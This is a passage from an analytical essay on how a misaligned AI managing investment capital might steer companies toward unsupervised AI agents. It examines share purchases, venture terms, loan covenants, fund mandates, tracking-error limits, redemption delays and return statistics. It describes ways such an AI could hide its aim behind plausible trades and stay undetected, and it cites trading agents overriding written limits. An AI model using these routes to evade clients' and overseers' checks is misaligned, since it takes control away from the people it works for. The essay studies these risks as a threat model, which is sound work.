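A fund that had bought existing shares could not have made a comparable threat, because selling them would not have taken cash or staff from OpenAI. The investors who planned to buy employees' shares had more influence, even though their money would have gone to the employees rather than to OpenAI, because backing away threatened the wealth of people the company could not do without. An AI-run fund could put itself in the same position by becoming the main buyer of employees' shares at a company that has not yet gone public.

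### Whether profit wears the defences down

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that listed companies tend to abandon their social commitments over time, partly because of takeovers. They called this "amoral drift". Suppose a woman owns ten shares in a company that has stopped burning coal. A buyer who wants to start again offers $110 for each $100 share. She dislikes the plan, but selling earns her an extra $100, and her ten shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome. Enough shareholders may do the same for the takeover to succeed. Directors who foresee this may go back to coal themselves to keep their jobs.

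For the same reason, many shareholders might sell their shares to a misaligned AI that wanted to buy the company, even if they feared what it would do. Hart and Zingales suggest defences that take the decision away from dispersed shareholders, such as unequal voting rights and a board like that of a charitable foundation.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that such defences will probably fail at AI companies because pressure for profit also comes from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers with large equity stakes. Like other shareholders, they want the share price to rise, but they can also cripple the company by leaving. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against ordinary shareholders when superstakeholders were the greater threat.

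The OpenAI episode fits this argument, but it is only one case. Research cited in the chapter is more encouraging. It suggests that companies owned by foundations can make good profits and may be better at keeping to a mission, especially when the foundation's directors stay separate from the company's managers. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so they are unlikely to develop the same commitment as foundation directors.

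Anthropic's listing has made it easier for employees to sell their shares. They could sell up to a tenth on the first day, and share-based pay gives them a continuing reason to care about the price. Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power, each own shares in it worth more than $100 billion. However, each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which weakens their personal motive for profit. A higher share price would still mean more money for the causes they support.

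The chapter considers other ways to protect a mission, such as giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. Such awards usually pay out after about three years, but some harms from AI might take much longer to appear. Companies could also issue low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The conversion would reduce existing shareholders' stakes, which gives them a reason to oppose abandoning it. This works only if enough investors will accept a low return.

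Amoral drift, like shareholder votes, would help a misaligned AI only when the AI's aim was also profitable. If the AI wanted Anthropic to release models with fewer safety tests, employees and suppliers might push for this too without any prompting.

### When the protected managers rely on AI

These defences can also protect a misaligned AI that is already inside a company. Suppose the founder with ten votes per share lets an AI plan the firm's strategy, and the AI begins to favour suppliers that serve its own aim. Other shareholders might notice the odd contracts, but they could not replace the founder, so the AI would only have to keep the founder's trust. A court would probably defer to the founder's judgement unless there was evidence of carelessness or a conflict of interest.

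Investors are sometimes right to object. Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes, resisted for years when shareholders raised policies on children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. Meta's voting structure protected its managers from these shareholders, who cared about harm to other people, as effectively as it would have protected them from a misaligned AI.

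At Anthropic, the managers' reliance on AI is likely to grow. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company plans to use AI to build better AI and will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If the founders came to depend on a misaligned system, the trust could replace most of the directors. But thezvi also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and they would be working with that system every day.

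## Does supplying new money give more control than owning shares?

A founder who holds most of the votes can ignore the other shareholders, but the company still has to pay its staff and suppliers. If its income does not cover those bills, it needs outside money, and whoever provides it can ask for something in return.

Suppose the imaginary fund offers to pay for a $1 billion factory if the $100 billion firm lets AI agents act without human approval. The firm pays $4 billion a year in dividends, so it could refuse the offer and fund the factory itself by cutting the dividend by a quarter for one year. A robotics start-up that has $10 million in the bank, spends $1 million a month and pays no dividend will run out of money in ten months. Its founders will find it harder to refuse unwelcome terms as that date approaches.

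Most large companies are in the first position. Members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, spent over $900 billion buying back their own shares in 2024, several times what companies raised by selling new shares in the United States that year. In a buyback, the company pays its investors, so threatening to withhold new money gives them little influence over it. Buybacks somewhat overstate this independence, because some companies borrow to pay for them and many have old debts to replace. But a large, profitable borrower can usually choose among many lenders.

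Companies depend on outside money mainly when they are young, in trouble, or have plans that cost far more than they earn. AI developers are in the last group, and their plans are currently the most expensive.

### What venture investors get for their money

Young companies often raise money by selling new shares to venture capital funds. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined contracts supplied by 14 venture capital firms, covering 213 investments made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999.

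Investors typically had a claim to about half of a company's profits, and founders to about 30 percent. The contracts set control separately from these claims. Investors had a majority of the votes after 53 percent of the financing rounds, and would have had one after 69 percent if the founders had missed all their targets. Boards had six members on average. Investors held most of the seats in only 25 percent of cases, and founders in 14 percent. In the rest, neither side had a majority, and outsiders both sides had agreed on often had the deciding votes.

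Many contracts shifted control to the investors if the company did badly. One gave them a majority of the votes if profits fell below an agreed level, and another gave them a majority of the board seats if the company failed to hire a chief executive within nine months. Venture contracts also commonly let investors veto major steps, such as a sale of the company. Founders can bargain for vetoes too, and one founder in the study could block a sale for three years as long as the company achieved at least 80 percent of the revenue and profit in its business plan.

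In almost 15 percent of the rounds, investors paid only part of the money at the start and the rest after the company had met certain conditions. Companies had to complete clinical tests, hire new executives, or produce a new business plan that the board approved, for example. In two rounds the investors paid just 5 percent up front. Investors can get a similar effect without these conditions by providing enough money for a year or two and then deciding whether to invest again. The 119 companies had gone through about three rounds each by May 1999.

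Kaplan and Stromberg treat venture investors as people who want a high return and gain little else from having control. The same contract clauses would work for an AI with a different aim. For example, if a contract releases the next $5 million only after the board approves a new business plan, an AI with enough influence on the board could insist on a plan that removes human approval.

An AI-run fund would seldom have that influence alone. A typical investment involved four venture funds, which the study counts as one, so an AI-run fund would often need the others' agreement to use their joint majority. The special rights also tend to end when a company succeeds. About 95 percent of the contracts turned the investors' shares into ordinary ones if the company listed on a stock exchange at a high enough price, typically three times what the investors had paid. The investors are therefore most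 likely to lose these rights in the companies that go on to matter most to the economy. The contracts are more than 25 years old, and founders of sought-after companies may get better terms today.

### What lenders can demand after a breach

Lenders get most of their influence from covenants, loan conditions whose breach gives the lender rights over the borrower. A covenant might require a company to keep its net worth (assets minus debts) above $1 billion. If net worth drops to $999 million, the lender can demand the whole loan back at once, even if the company has never missed a payment.

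Lenders rarely do this. They usually waive the breach and ask for changes in return. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in a draft of *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, describe the case of Digital Generation Systems, which breached a debt covenant in 2005. Its lenders granted a waiver, but they cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised the interest rate by one percentage point and halved the amount it could invest. The company was not close to bankruptcy, and it had very strong cash flows the next year.

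Breaches are common. In the 2012 published version, Nini and colleagues report that 10 to 20 percent of US non-financial firms were in breach of a financial covenant each year from 1996 to 2008.

Companies usually breach covenants when business is bad, and they might then invest less anyway, so it is hard to isolate the lender's effect on investment. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, addressed this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just on either side of a covenant's threshold. A company with a net worth of $1.05 billion is much like one with $0.95 billion, but only the second has breached a covenant requiring at least $1 billion. If investment drops suddenly at the threshold, the lender's new rights probably caused the drop.

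Chava and Roberts studied US companies with loans from 1994 to 2005 whose covenants set a minimum for net worth or for short-term assets relative to short-term debts. After a breach, investment in buildings and equipment fell by about 13 percent. The result was nearly the same when they looked only at companies close to the minimum. They inferred breaches from companies' accounts, so they may have counted some that never happened.

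Nini and colleagues found that lenders also affect who runs the company. The probability that a company forced out its chief executive was steady at about 1.5 percent in the quarters before it breached a covenant and rose to roughly 4 percent in the quarter after, so most chief executives still kept their jobs. The increase remained when they adjusted for the company's performance, including the accounting figures that covenants use. Lenders have no vote on the chief executive, but the board needs their waiver, so it has a reason to listen to them.

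These powers are better for stopping a company from doing something than for making it do something new. After a breach, companies made fewer acquisitions, paid out less to shareholders and sold assets. Shareholders had little reason to object, since their shares then earned about 5 percent a year more than others of similar risk. If a misaligned AI used a breach to demand something that hurt the company, shareholders and managers would have good reason to look for another lender, though few lenders offer attractive terms to a company in breach.

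The AI could also write its demand into the loan from the start. A covenant can require or forbid almost any lawful act, including changes to how a company supervises its AI agents. The company would have to agree to the covenant, so the AI would have to offer a lower interest rate or find a borrower with few alternatives.

### What happened when banks left coal

A lender can also refuse to lend. From 2014 to 2021, 82 banks announced policies that restricted their financing of coal. *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) estimates that banks with such policies had previously provided 60 percent of the coal industry's debt.

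The policies varied widely, so Green and Vallee scored each one from 0 to 1, according to how many of a standard set of coal deals it banned. At its strictest, the policy of Barclays, a British bank, scored 0.93, while that of MUFG, a Japanese bank, scored 0.14. They then calculated how exposed each coal company was, based on which banks it had used from 2009 to 2013. A company that had raised half its debt through each of these two banks would have an exposure of

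0.5 × 0.93 + 0.5 × 0.14 ≈ 0.54

Companies had chosen their banks before the policies existed, so the policies could not have influenced those choices. Green and Vallee compared companies in the same country and of similar size, which helps separate the effect of the policies from a general decline in coal.

Companies with one standard deviation more exposure raised about 20 percent less debt a year and showed little sign of replacing it by borrowing from new banks or selling shares. After 2015, their coal power plants were 41 percent more likely to close in any given year. The effects on borrowing were larger for small companies and for those that did little besides coal.

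The effect was probably less uniform than the 20 percent figure suggests. Most of the decline came from companies that raised no debt in some years, and the chance of raising any debt in a given year fell by only 3.2 percentage points. Among companies that did borrow, the amount did not fall significantly. The estimate of avoided carbon emissions shrank from one gigaton in the 2024 draft to 0.62 gigaton in the published article.

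Other attempts to cut off credit have failed. In Operation Choke Point, the US Department of Justice pressed some banks to limit their business with controversial industries, such as payday lending. Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, used confidential loan records to follow the affected firms. They found that the targeted banks lent less, but most firms replaced all of the lost credit at other banks. Green and Vallee attribute the difference to the number of banks involved, because only a few took part in Operation Choke Point, while most of the coal industry's lenders adopted exit policies.

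Banks may also fail to carry out their own policies. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* examines banks' earlier promises to stop funding companies that blast the tops off mountains to reach coal. It found no meaningful change in average lending or in this kind of mining. This is better evidence about whether banks keep such promises than about what happens when companies lose credit.

Green and Vallee's data end in 2021, and coal companies have found new lenders since then. After Australian banks stopped financing coal, coal companies there borrowed from Japanese and Chinese lenders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026). The finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, said in 2023 that coal producers were finding it increasingly hard to attract outside funding. Whitehaven still borrowed $1.1 billion from 17 private lenders and one bank to buy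 two mines, according to Engineering News' *Private credit dominates Whitehaven Coal's $1.1bn loan*. Banks have also been returning to fossil fuels. The 65 largest committed more than $900 billion to coal, oil and gas companies in 2025, the second yearly rise in a row, according to Holder in *'Climate Chaos'*.

An AI-run fund that refused to lend to companies with human approval rules would therefore probably achieve little unless most of the companies' other lenders also refused. It could gain more influence by lending to companies that all other lenders had abandoned, because those companies would depend on it for loans.

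### When one fund holds the whole loan

Most of Whitehaven's lenders were in private credit, where funds lend their clients' money to companies without a bank in between. Common estimates put the market at around $2 trillion worldwide in the mid-2020s, though they differ in what they count. These funds used to lend mostly to companies held by private equity firms or a few owners. By 2025 they were also seeking out large listed companies, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Firms Eye Public Companies as Their Next Target* (2025).

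In a large bank loan, a group of lenders called a syndicate shares the risk, and a waiver usually needs the consent of most of them. A private credit fund may hold an entire loan and decide alone. Chava and Roberts found that a breach reduced quarterly investment by 2.3 percent of a company's capital when it had a single lender, but only 0.3 percent when it had borrowed from a large syndicate. This gap does not show how much influence a lender gains by acting alone, because companies with a single lender may have been harder to monitor or less trustworthy, which would have given their lenders more reason to step in. Some private loans also have many lenders. Whitehaven had 18, and the largest provided $185 million, or about 17 percent of the total.

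Competition limits what private lenders can ask for. In 2025 many borrowers negotiated with private lenders and banks at the same time, according to the law firm Proskauer. Lenders also have reason not to use their rights, because pushing a struggling borrower too hard may lose them their own money. Bloomberg's *Private Lender Moves Risk Extend-and-Pretend Path to Bankruptcy* (2025) describes private lenders who eased the terms of existing loans to avoid costly restructurings. A misaligned AI might carry out threats that an ordinary lender would not, but its clients would bear the losses.

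### Anthropic's suppliers, lenders and shareholders

In the AI industry, one company may supply another with equipment, lend it money and own its shares. For example, Anthropic gets computing equipment from the chip company Broadcom, which also offers it financing toward the rental payments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026. Google, another supplier, has promised Anthropic financing and owns 13.4 percent of its shares.

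The shares probably give Broadcom and Google the least influence. Both bought a class of shares without general voting rights, and selling them would not take cash from Anthropic.

The financing comes with more rights than the shares. Before the listing, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions. Google then bought about $10 billion of new shares, which reduced the promised financing to $10 billion. Anthropic got the money for the shares at once, without having to meet the conditions. Google gave up some of its influence because it could no longer threaten to withhold that money.

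The listing and the accompanying private share sale left Anthropic with an estimated $117 billion after costs. Payments of about $70.7 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, so Anthropic could cover them from the new cash alone. That gives anyone who offers it a loan in 2027 less bargaining power. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If its revenue falls short of expectations, it will need outside money again.

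The supply of computing power is probably the strongest source of influence over Anthropic. Anthropic can keep cash in reserve, but it cannot quickly replace a data centre full of chips. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2023, when its work depended on Microsoft's computers. Anthropic has several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would also lose a huge customer and damage the value of its own shares. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts specify when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, but that these terms do not show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

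An AI that controlled only an investment fund would have no chips to withhold. It would have to buy computing power and rent it out, or finance someone who did.

### What an AI could demand from young firms

The imaginary fund could control a decision at the robotics start-up if the start-up needed money soon, had few other offers and signed a contract that let the fund enforce its demand. Many young companies need money soon, but a promising one can usually attract several investors.

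The fund could make up for that by offering a better price. Suppose the start-up wants $30 million and other investors would provide it for 25 percent of the company, which values the company at $120 million including the new money. The fund asks for only 20 percent, on condition that the start-up lets AI agents act without human approval. At the other investors' valuation, the fund's stake is worth $24 million, so the fund overpays by $6 million, and the founders and earlier investors keep an extra 5 percent.

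With a 2-point lead over its rivals, the fund could give up $2 billion a year. That would pay for about 330 such deals, which would require $10 billion of investment in total. By comparison, lowering the $100 billion firm's cost of capital by one percentage point through share purchases would take at least $13 billion.

Whether the third condition holds depends partly on when the fund pays. If it paid all $30 million at the start, the founders could restore human approval a month later, and the fund would have to go to court or rely on its votes. If it paid $10 million at a time and checked before each payment, the founders would have a reason to comply until the last payment. After that, the fund's influence would depend on whether the start-up needed another round and who else would fund it.

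The AI would need no special clause if it funded founders who already wanted to work without human approval. Its choice of founders would have little effect if other investors readily funded the ones it turned down. The effect would be larger in a field that few investors understood, or in a year when most had stopped making new investments.

Many of the 330 start-ups would fail, and the AI could not know in advance which ones would matter. The most successful might go public within ten years and end the fund's special rights. But by then they might have designed their products and hired their staff around agents that nobody supervised, and putting people back in charge could be expensive. The fund could hide why it wanted the agents left unsupervised, but the founders, their lawyers and the other investors would all see the demand in the contract.

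## Can clients, mandates and lenders stop an AI manager from steering?

A founder who gets a better price for letting AI agents work unsupervised has little reason to complain about the fund that offered it. The fund's clients pay for the deal, and they have some power to stop it, because they can restrict what the AI buys or withdraw their money. If the fund has borrowed, its lenders can force it to sell. Some of these powers would hinder a misaligned AI, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

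### What a mandate rules out

If a client's mandate permitted only shares in large US companies, the AI could not make the start-up deals that gave the imaginary fund so much influence, however well it argued for them. But a client who hires a venture capital fund wants it to buy stakes in young companies and bargain over the terms, so the fund's mandate has to allow such deals.

Mandates also limit how much a manager may put into one company. The Investment Company Act of 1940 sets minimum limits for US mutual funds that call themselves diversified. Within three quarters of its assets, such a fund may invest at most 5 percent of its total assets in any one company and hold at most 10 percent of that company's votes. Neither limit applies to the remaining quarter, though tax rules generally keep funds from putting more than 25 percent of their assets into one company.

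If the imaginary $100 billion fund were a diversified mutual fund, it could use the unrestricted $25 billion to buy a quarter of the $100 billion firm. With the other $75 billion, it could buy 5 percent of each of fifteen more firms of the same size. The rule, which does not apply to hedge funds, protects clients from the collapse of a single company, but it would leave an AI with plenty of votes.

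Many pension funds set a tighter limit by capping tracking error, the yearly standard deviation of the gap between a fund's return and its benchmark's. Suppose the cap is 2 percent, and each share's return differs from the benchmark's by a standard deviation of 30 percent a year, independently of the others. If the imaginary fund put all its money into twenty equal stakes, its tracking error would be 30 / √20, or about 6.7 percent, far above the cap. If it instead held an extra 0.5 percent of its assets in each of 100 firms, the tracking error would be

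√100 × 0.5% × 30% = 1.5%

The fund could therefore stay within its mandate while tilting half its money toward firms that let AI agents act without human approval. If each of those firms was worth $100 billion, the fund would gain only an extra 0.5 percent of each. The tracking error would be higher if the favoured firms' share prices tended to rise and fall together.

These limits restrict what a manager buys and how much, but not its reasons for buying. They also cover only the problems that the people who wrote them foresaw. *How to Count AIs* cites research by David Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade shares developed "pump-and-dump" strategies without being asked to, pushing up a price in order to sell at the peak. A limit on the size of each holding would not necessarily prevent that.

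### Limits in writing and limits in software

A fund can enforce its mandate with pre-trade checks, which are programs that reject any order that would break the mandate's limits before it reaches the exchange. If the limit is $5 billion in one firm and the fund already holds $4.9 billion, the checks will block an order for another $200 million. Since 2011, US rules have also required brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. A weaker alternative is to include the mandate in the AI's instructions and rely on it to comply.

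*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a pair of cryptocurrency platforms. Users of both could write instructions for their agent and set five sliders, including one for how often it should trade. On the first platform, where 3,505 agents traded real money for 21 days, the sliders took precedence over written instructions. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded somewhat more when strongly instructed to, but the slider still held them to a low rate. On the second, where agents mostly traded simulated money at live prices, written instructions routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider. The two platforms shared much of their design, so a user could easily have expected the same slider to work on both.

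Asking an agent to think about a risk did not make it more careful either. On the second platform, agents often calculated how far the price could move against them before the platform closed their position. They bet just as much with this calculation as without it, and the platform closed their positions more often (5.8 percent of the time, against 1.2 percent). Barton and colleagues suspect that agents tended to state the figure when they already meant to take a big risk. They conclude that risk limits should be built into the software that handles the orders.

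They built and ran both platforms themselves. The agents were trading crypto for their owners and showed no sign of a hidden aim. An AI with a hidden aim would have more reason to look for gaps in written instructions, so the case for putting limits in software is probably stronger for such an AI.

The second platform also showed agents a list that included the three coins with the largest gains. Agents chose the third-ranked coin about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out, although they were free to trade either. Whoever draws up a shortlist has a lot of influence over the choice. When an AI manager proposes trades for people to approve, it draws up the shortlist. They can reject a trade, but they may never learn which companies the AI passed over.

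*The Agentic ETF* (2026) proposes exchange-traded funds run by AI agents. It predicts that existing US fund rules would apply, so each fund would have to disclose how its agents work and how people control them. An agent that could not prove what it had done, or that people could not halt, would struggle to qualify. The paper has not tested these predictions with a live fund.

### One week at Poesis

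Poesis, a ten-person investment firm in California, uses AI agents to research companies and propose trades, according to *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026). Co-founder Alex Popa and his team set the risk limits and approve every trade before it goes ahead. The strategy, called AI Clarity, holds shares in 80 to 100 large US companies. It has used only the founders' own money since August 2026 and is due to open to clients in early 2027.

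AI Clarity aims to hold each share for about three years. With 90 companies, that means replacing about 30 a year, or one every twelve days, which leaves people plenty of time to examine each choice. Human approval would be a much weaker check on a strategy that traded hundreds of times a day. It is therefore most practical for patient shareholders, who are also the ones managers have most reason to listen to. But the founders hope to manage billions of dollars with fewer than 100 employees, which would give each person more trades to check.

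Poesis also ran a week-long experiment in which teams of agents managed two strategies entirely on their own, according to The Insider, which cites a Bloomberg article. One strategy made long-term investments in the style of Warren Buffett, and the other traded quickly while trying to cancel out the effect of market-wide movements on its returns. Both stayed within their mandates.

The absence of a breach is very little evidence that the AI would keep to its mandate, because the two strategies ran for only five days each. If an AI broke its mandate on one trading day in 21, or about once a month, two five-day runs would still pass without a breach about 61 percent of the time. The long-term strategy may also have made few decisions after buying its first shares. Jim Moran, a blogger who co-founded a data company for investors, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that most public experiments with AI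 trading are still too short and noisy to support firm conclusions.

Evidence from outside finance suggests that capable AI systems do not always keep to their limits. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. An investment firm would be taking a considerable risk if it relied only on a written mandate to constrain such a model.

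A year without a breach of its mandate would not show that an AI manager had no other aims. An AI that wanted companies to stop requiring human approval could pick 90 permitted companies to further that aim, give a sound financial reason for each, and never break a rule.

### How quickly clients can leave

Clients can withdraw their money for any reason, but most of the evidence on when they do so concerns returns. In *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998), Erik Sirri and Peter Tufano found that investors in US equity funds from 1971 to 1990 poured money into the funds with the best recent returns but were slow to leave the worst ones. A mutual fund whose AI gave up some returns to steer firms might keep most of its clients, although it would attract few new ones.

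Pension funds are less forgiving of poor performance. Diane Del Guercio and Paula Tkac found in *The Determinants of the Flow of Funds of Managed Portfolios* (2002) that pension funds withdrew money from managers who did badly and did not rush to invest with those who had the best recent returns.

The way mutual fund investors move their money also rewards gambling. Suppose a bet has an equal chance of putting a fund 20 points ahead of its rivals or 20 points behind. If success brings in 30 percent more client money and failure drives away 5 percent, then on average the bet increases the fund's client money by 12.5 percent and gains clients nothing. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison showed in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (1997) that funds respond to incentives like this by changing how much risk they take toward the end of the year. A human manager gambles this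 way to earn higher fees, and a misaligned AI might do so to control more capital.

Clients who discovered the AI's aim would still need time to withdraw their money. US mutual funds must normally pay within seven days, but hedge funds often pay only at the end of a quarter and require notice. Suppose a client of the imaginary fund learns on 1 February 2027 that the AI is steering, and the contract requires 60 days' notice. The quarter ends in 58 days, so the client has to wait until 30 June. Most large US companies hold their annual meetings between April and June, so the AI could still vote the client's share of the portfolio at nearly all of those meetings.

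Clients can wait much longer to withdraw their money from some funds. A lock-up bars withdrawals for a fixed period after a client invests, commonly a year. Some funds also have a gate, which caps total withdrawals on each withdrawal date. If the gate limited withdrawals to 25 percent of the remaining fund each quarter and every client wanted to leave, the AI would still control about 32 percent of the money after four quarterly withdrawals.

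In a closed-end fund, investors can leave only by selling their shares to someone else, so the manager keeps all the capital. Private equity funds also keep their investors' money for years, though their contracts often let a large majority of investors replace the manager. Funds that buy whole companies or lend to them privately need long-term capital because they cannot sell these holdings quickly. The threat of withdrawal is therefore weakest for some of the capital that brings the most influence.

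### What lenders did to Situational Awareness

Lenders can act much faster than clients. Banks lend hedge funds money to buy shares, and the banks hold those shares as security. If the shares fall too far, the bank makes a margin call, a demand that the fund put up more cash or sell some of its holdings.

Suppose a fund with $10 billion of its own money borrows another $10 billion and buys $20 billion of shares. The bank requires the fund's own money to make up at least 30 percent of the value of the shares. A 29 percent fall in prices leaves the shares worth $14.2 billion and the fund's own money at $4.2 billion, which is just under 30 percent, so the bank makes a margin call. If the fund had borrowed $20 billion and bought $30 billion of shares, a 5 percent fall would have led to a margin call.

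In July 2026 lenders helped force Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by people, to unwind most of its large portfolio within days. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the fund, which invests in companies that he expects to benefit from AI. Helped by borrowed money, it gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). Then AI shares fell sharply. The fund's portfolio lost 67 percent of its value in July, and it had to unwind most of its $16 billion in listed shares, according to Reuters' *With Situational Awareness AI deal, Citadel's Griffin rides to the rescue again*.

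Banks that had lent against the fund's holdings put pressure on it, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm, approached the fund on 29 July. In less than 24 hours, Citadel bought most of the listed shares at a 10 percent discount, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). Reuters described the purchase less precisely, as "a chunk" of the portfolio.

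The fund told investors in a letter that it had lost 65 percent after fees over the whole third quarter. Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says* takes that figure from the Wall Street Journal, which saw the letter. The fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year to September because of its large earlier gains.

If a misaligned AI had run the fund, it would have lost control of billions of dollars in shares long before a typical hedge fund client could have withdrawn. But the banks wanted their loans repaid, and the fund's aims did not matter to them. In June, when the fund was far ahead for the year, they would have had little reason to interfere, whatever it was trying to do. The SEC also took an interest only after the losses. Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) reported in August that the agency had sent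 subpoenas to major banks about the fund's trading.

The fund also survived. Aschenbrenner stayed in charge, and it kept a stake in Anthropic that had been its largest private holding. Citadel bought listed shares, which it could value and take over in a day. Stakes in private companies are harder to sell that quickly, so a margin call may leave a fund with the holdings that give it closer relationships with companies.

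An AI could avoid margin calls by not borrowing. It would earn less in good years, but no bank could force it to sell. The agents Barton and colleagues studied were less cautious. On the second platform, their typical position was five times the money they had put up for it, in both calm and volatile markets. The platform forcibly closed 0.7 percent of positions in the calmest markets and 4.3 percent in the most volatile. A more capable AI with long-term plans would presumably notice that borrowing exposes it to forced sales.

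### When there is no client to leave

Some funds have few outside clients. Abundance, a hedge fund in California, has stock-picking strategies that AI runs alone, and for now it mostly trades its own capital, according to News India Times' *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*. It raised $100 million by selling stakes in the firm. No client can redeem that money, but people own the firm and can switch the AI off.

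If an AI manager owned the capital it invested, no outsider could withdraw the money or set a mandate. But only people and legal entities such as companies can legally own assets, and an AI system is neither. If an AI agent makes $1 million in a brokerage account, the money belongs to the account holder. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

An AI with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet could spend the money in it without legally owning it, but using that money to influence companies would be harder. Banks and brokers have to identify their customers, so the AI would need a person or a company to open an account and buy shares for it.

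An ordinary company does not solve the problem, because people have to sit on its board. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons. The directors could agree to do whatever the AI recommended, but they would keep their legal duties and could change their minds.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a way round this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It uses a limited liability company (LLC), a business whose owners, called members, can arrange its management largely as they like. A person sets up an LLC, signs an agreement that the company will act as a piece of software decides, transfers money to the company and then resigns as its only member. The software would then control a legal entity that nobody owned. Many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern thought a carefully written agreement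 could get round such rules, but Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, doubted that courts would accept the arrangement.

In 2021, Wyoming allowed organisations that run on blockchain software to register as LLCs and let that software manage them, but only if people could still update it.

Lynn LoPucki, who also studied such entities, wanted the law to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thought they would be useful mainly for crime. *How to Count AIs* instead proposes a new legal entity for AI to run, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or "A-corp". Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners would have to be identifiable people. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then take any lawful action for the A-corp and pass limited powers to other AI systems. Only actions taken with the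 certificate would legally count as the A-corp's.

The main change for an AI that wanted to steer companies would be that it no longer had a human director. It could buy shares, lend money and sign contracts without a person's signature. It would still have a human owner, so its freedom to steer would depend heavily on how easily the owner could replace it or withdraw money. Owners who could do both within a day would have more power over the AI than most hedge fund clients have over their managers, though they would lose almost all of it if they stopped paying attention.

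*How to Count AIs* argues that A-corps would make AI easier to govern. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve nearly anything, so it would have reason to obey the law if breaking it could cost the A-corp its assets. Human owners could also be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. To stop A-corps from moving to countries with weak rules, governments could make compliance a condition of access to US markets and computing power.

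Those penalties would deter fraud, but steering is often legal. No court would fine an A-corp for preferring companies that leave AI agents unsupervised, or for offering them cheaper capital. The proposal might even make steering easier. It includes the prediction that AI managers will share power only with systems that have the same goals, and that A-corps that fail to do so will waste their resources and die out. The surviving A-corps would each have their own money and pursue a consistent set of goals, which would make them easier to hold responsible but also better able to carry out a long-term plan.

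But they would have to start small. An A-corp with $100 million that earned 8 percent a year and spent nothing would need about 90 years to match the imaginary fund's $100 billion, or about 38 years at 20 percent. It could grow faster by borrowing or by selling shares in itself, but its lenders and new shareholders could then demand terms of their own.

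## Would steering show up in a fund's returns?

Most clients judge a fund by comparing its returns with a benchmark, such as an index of large US companies, and some withdraw their money when the fund falls behind. These withdrawals could discipline a misaligned AI that spends clients' money on its own aim, but only if clients can distinguish the resulting loss from bad luck.

### How long a shortfall takes to notice

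Suppose steering costs the imaginary $100 billion fund 1 percent a year, and its tracking error is 5 percent. In about two years out of three, the fund will finish somewhere between 6 percent behind its benchmark and 4 percent ahead, so one year's result tells the client very little. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over a longer period. The t-statistic compares the average shortfall with the luck that remains:

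t = a × √T / s

Here, *a* is the yearly shortfall, *s* is the tracking error and *T* is the number of years. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of at least 2, which a fund with no true shortfall would reach by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

| True yearly shortfall | Years to reach 2 with tracking error of 2 percent | Years to reach 2 with tracking error of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
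| 0.5 percent | 64 | 400 |
| 1 percent | 16 | 100 |
| 2 percent | 4 | 25 |
| 5 percent | Under 1 | 4 |

Even after the length of time shown in the table, the t-statistic would still be below 2 about half the time, by chance. Checking monthly returns instead of yearly ones doesn't help, because it gives more observations but each is noisier relative to the shortfall, and the two effects cancel exactly.

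Clients can act on weaker evidence, but then they will also dismiss many honest managers. If a client fired every manager who was behind the benchmark after three years, it would fire the steering AI with a tracking error of 5 percent about 64 percent of the time, and an honest manager with no skill and the same tracking error 50 percent of the time.

The formula also assumes that the AI would match the benchmark if it did not steer. If an AI would otherwise beat the benchmark and steering used up only the excess return, the client would see no shortfall, however long they waited.

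### What research on skill and luck found

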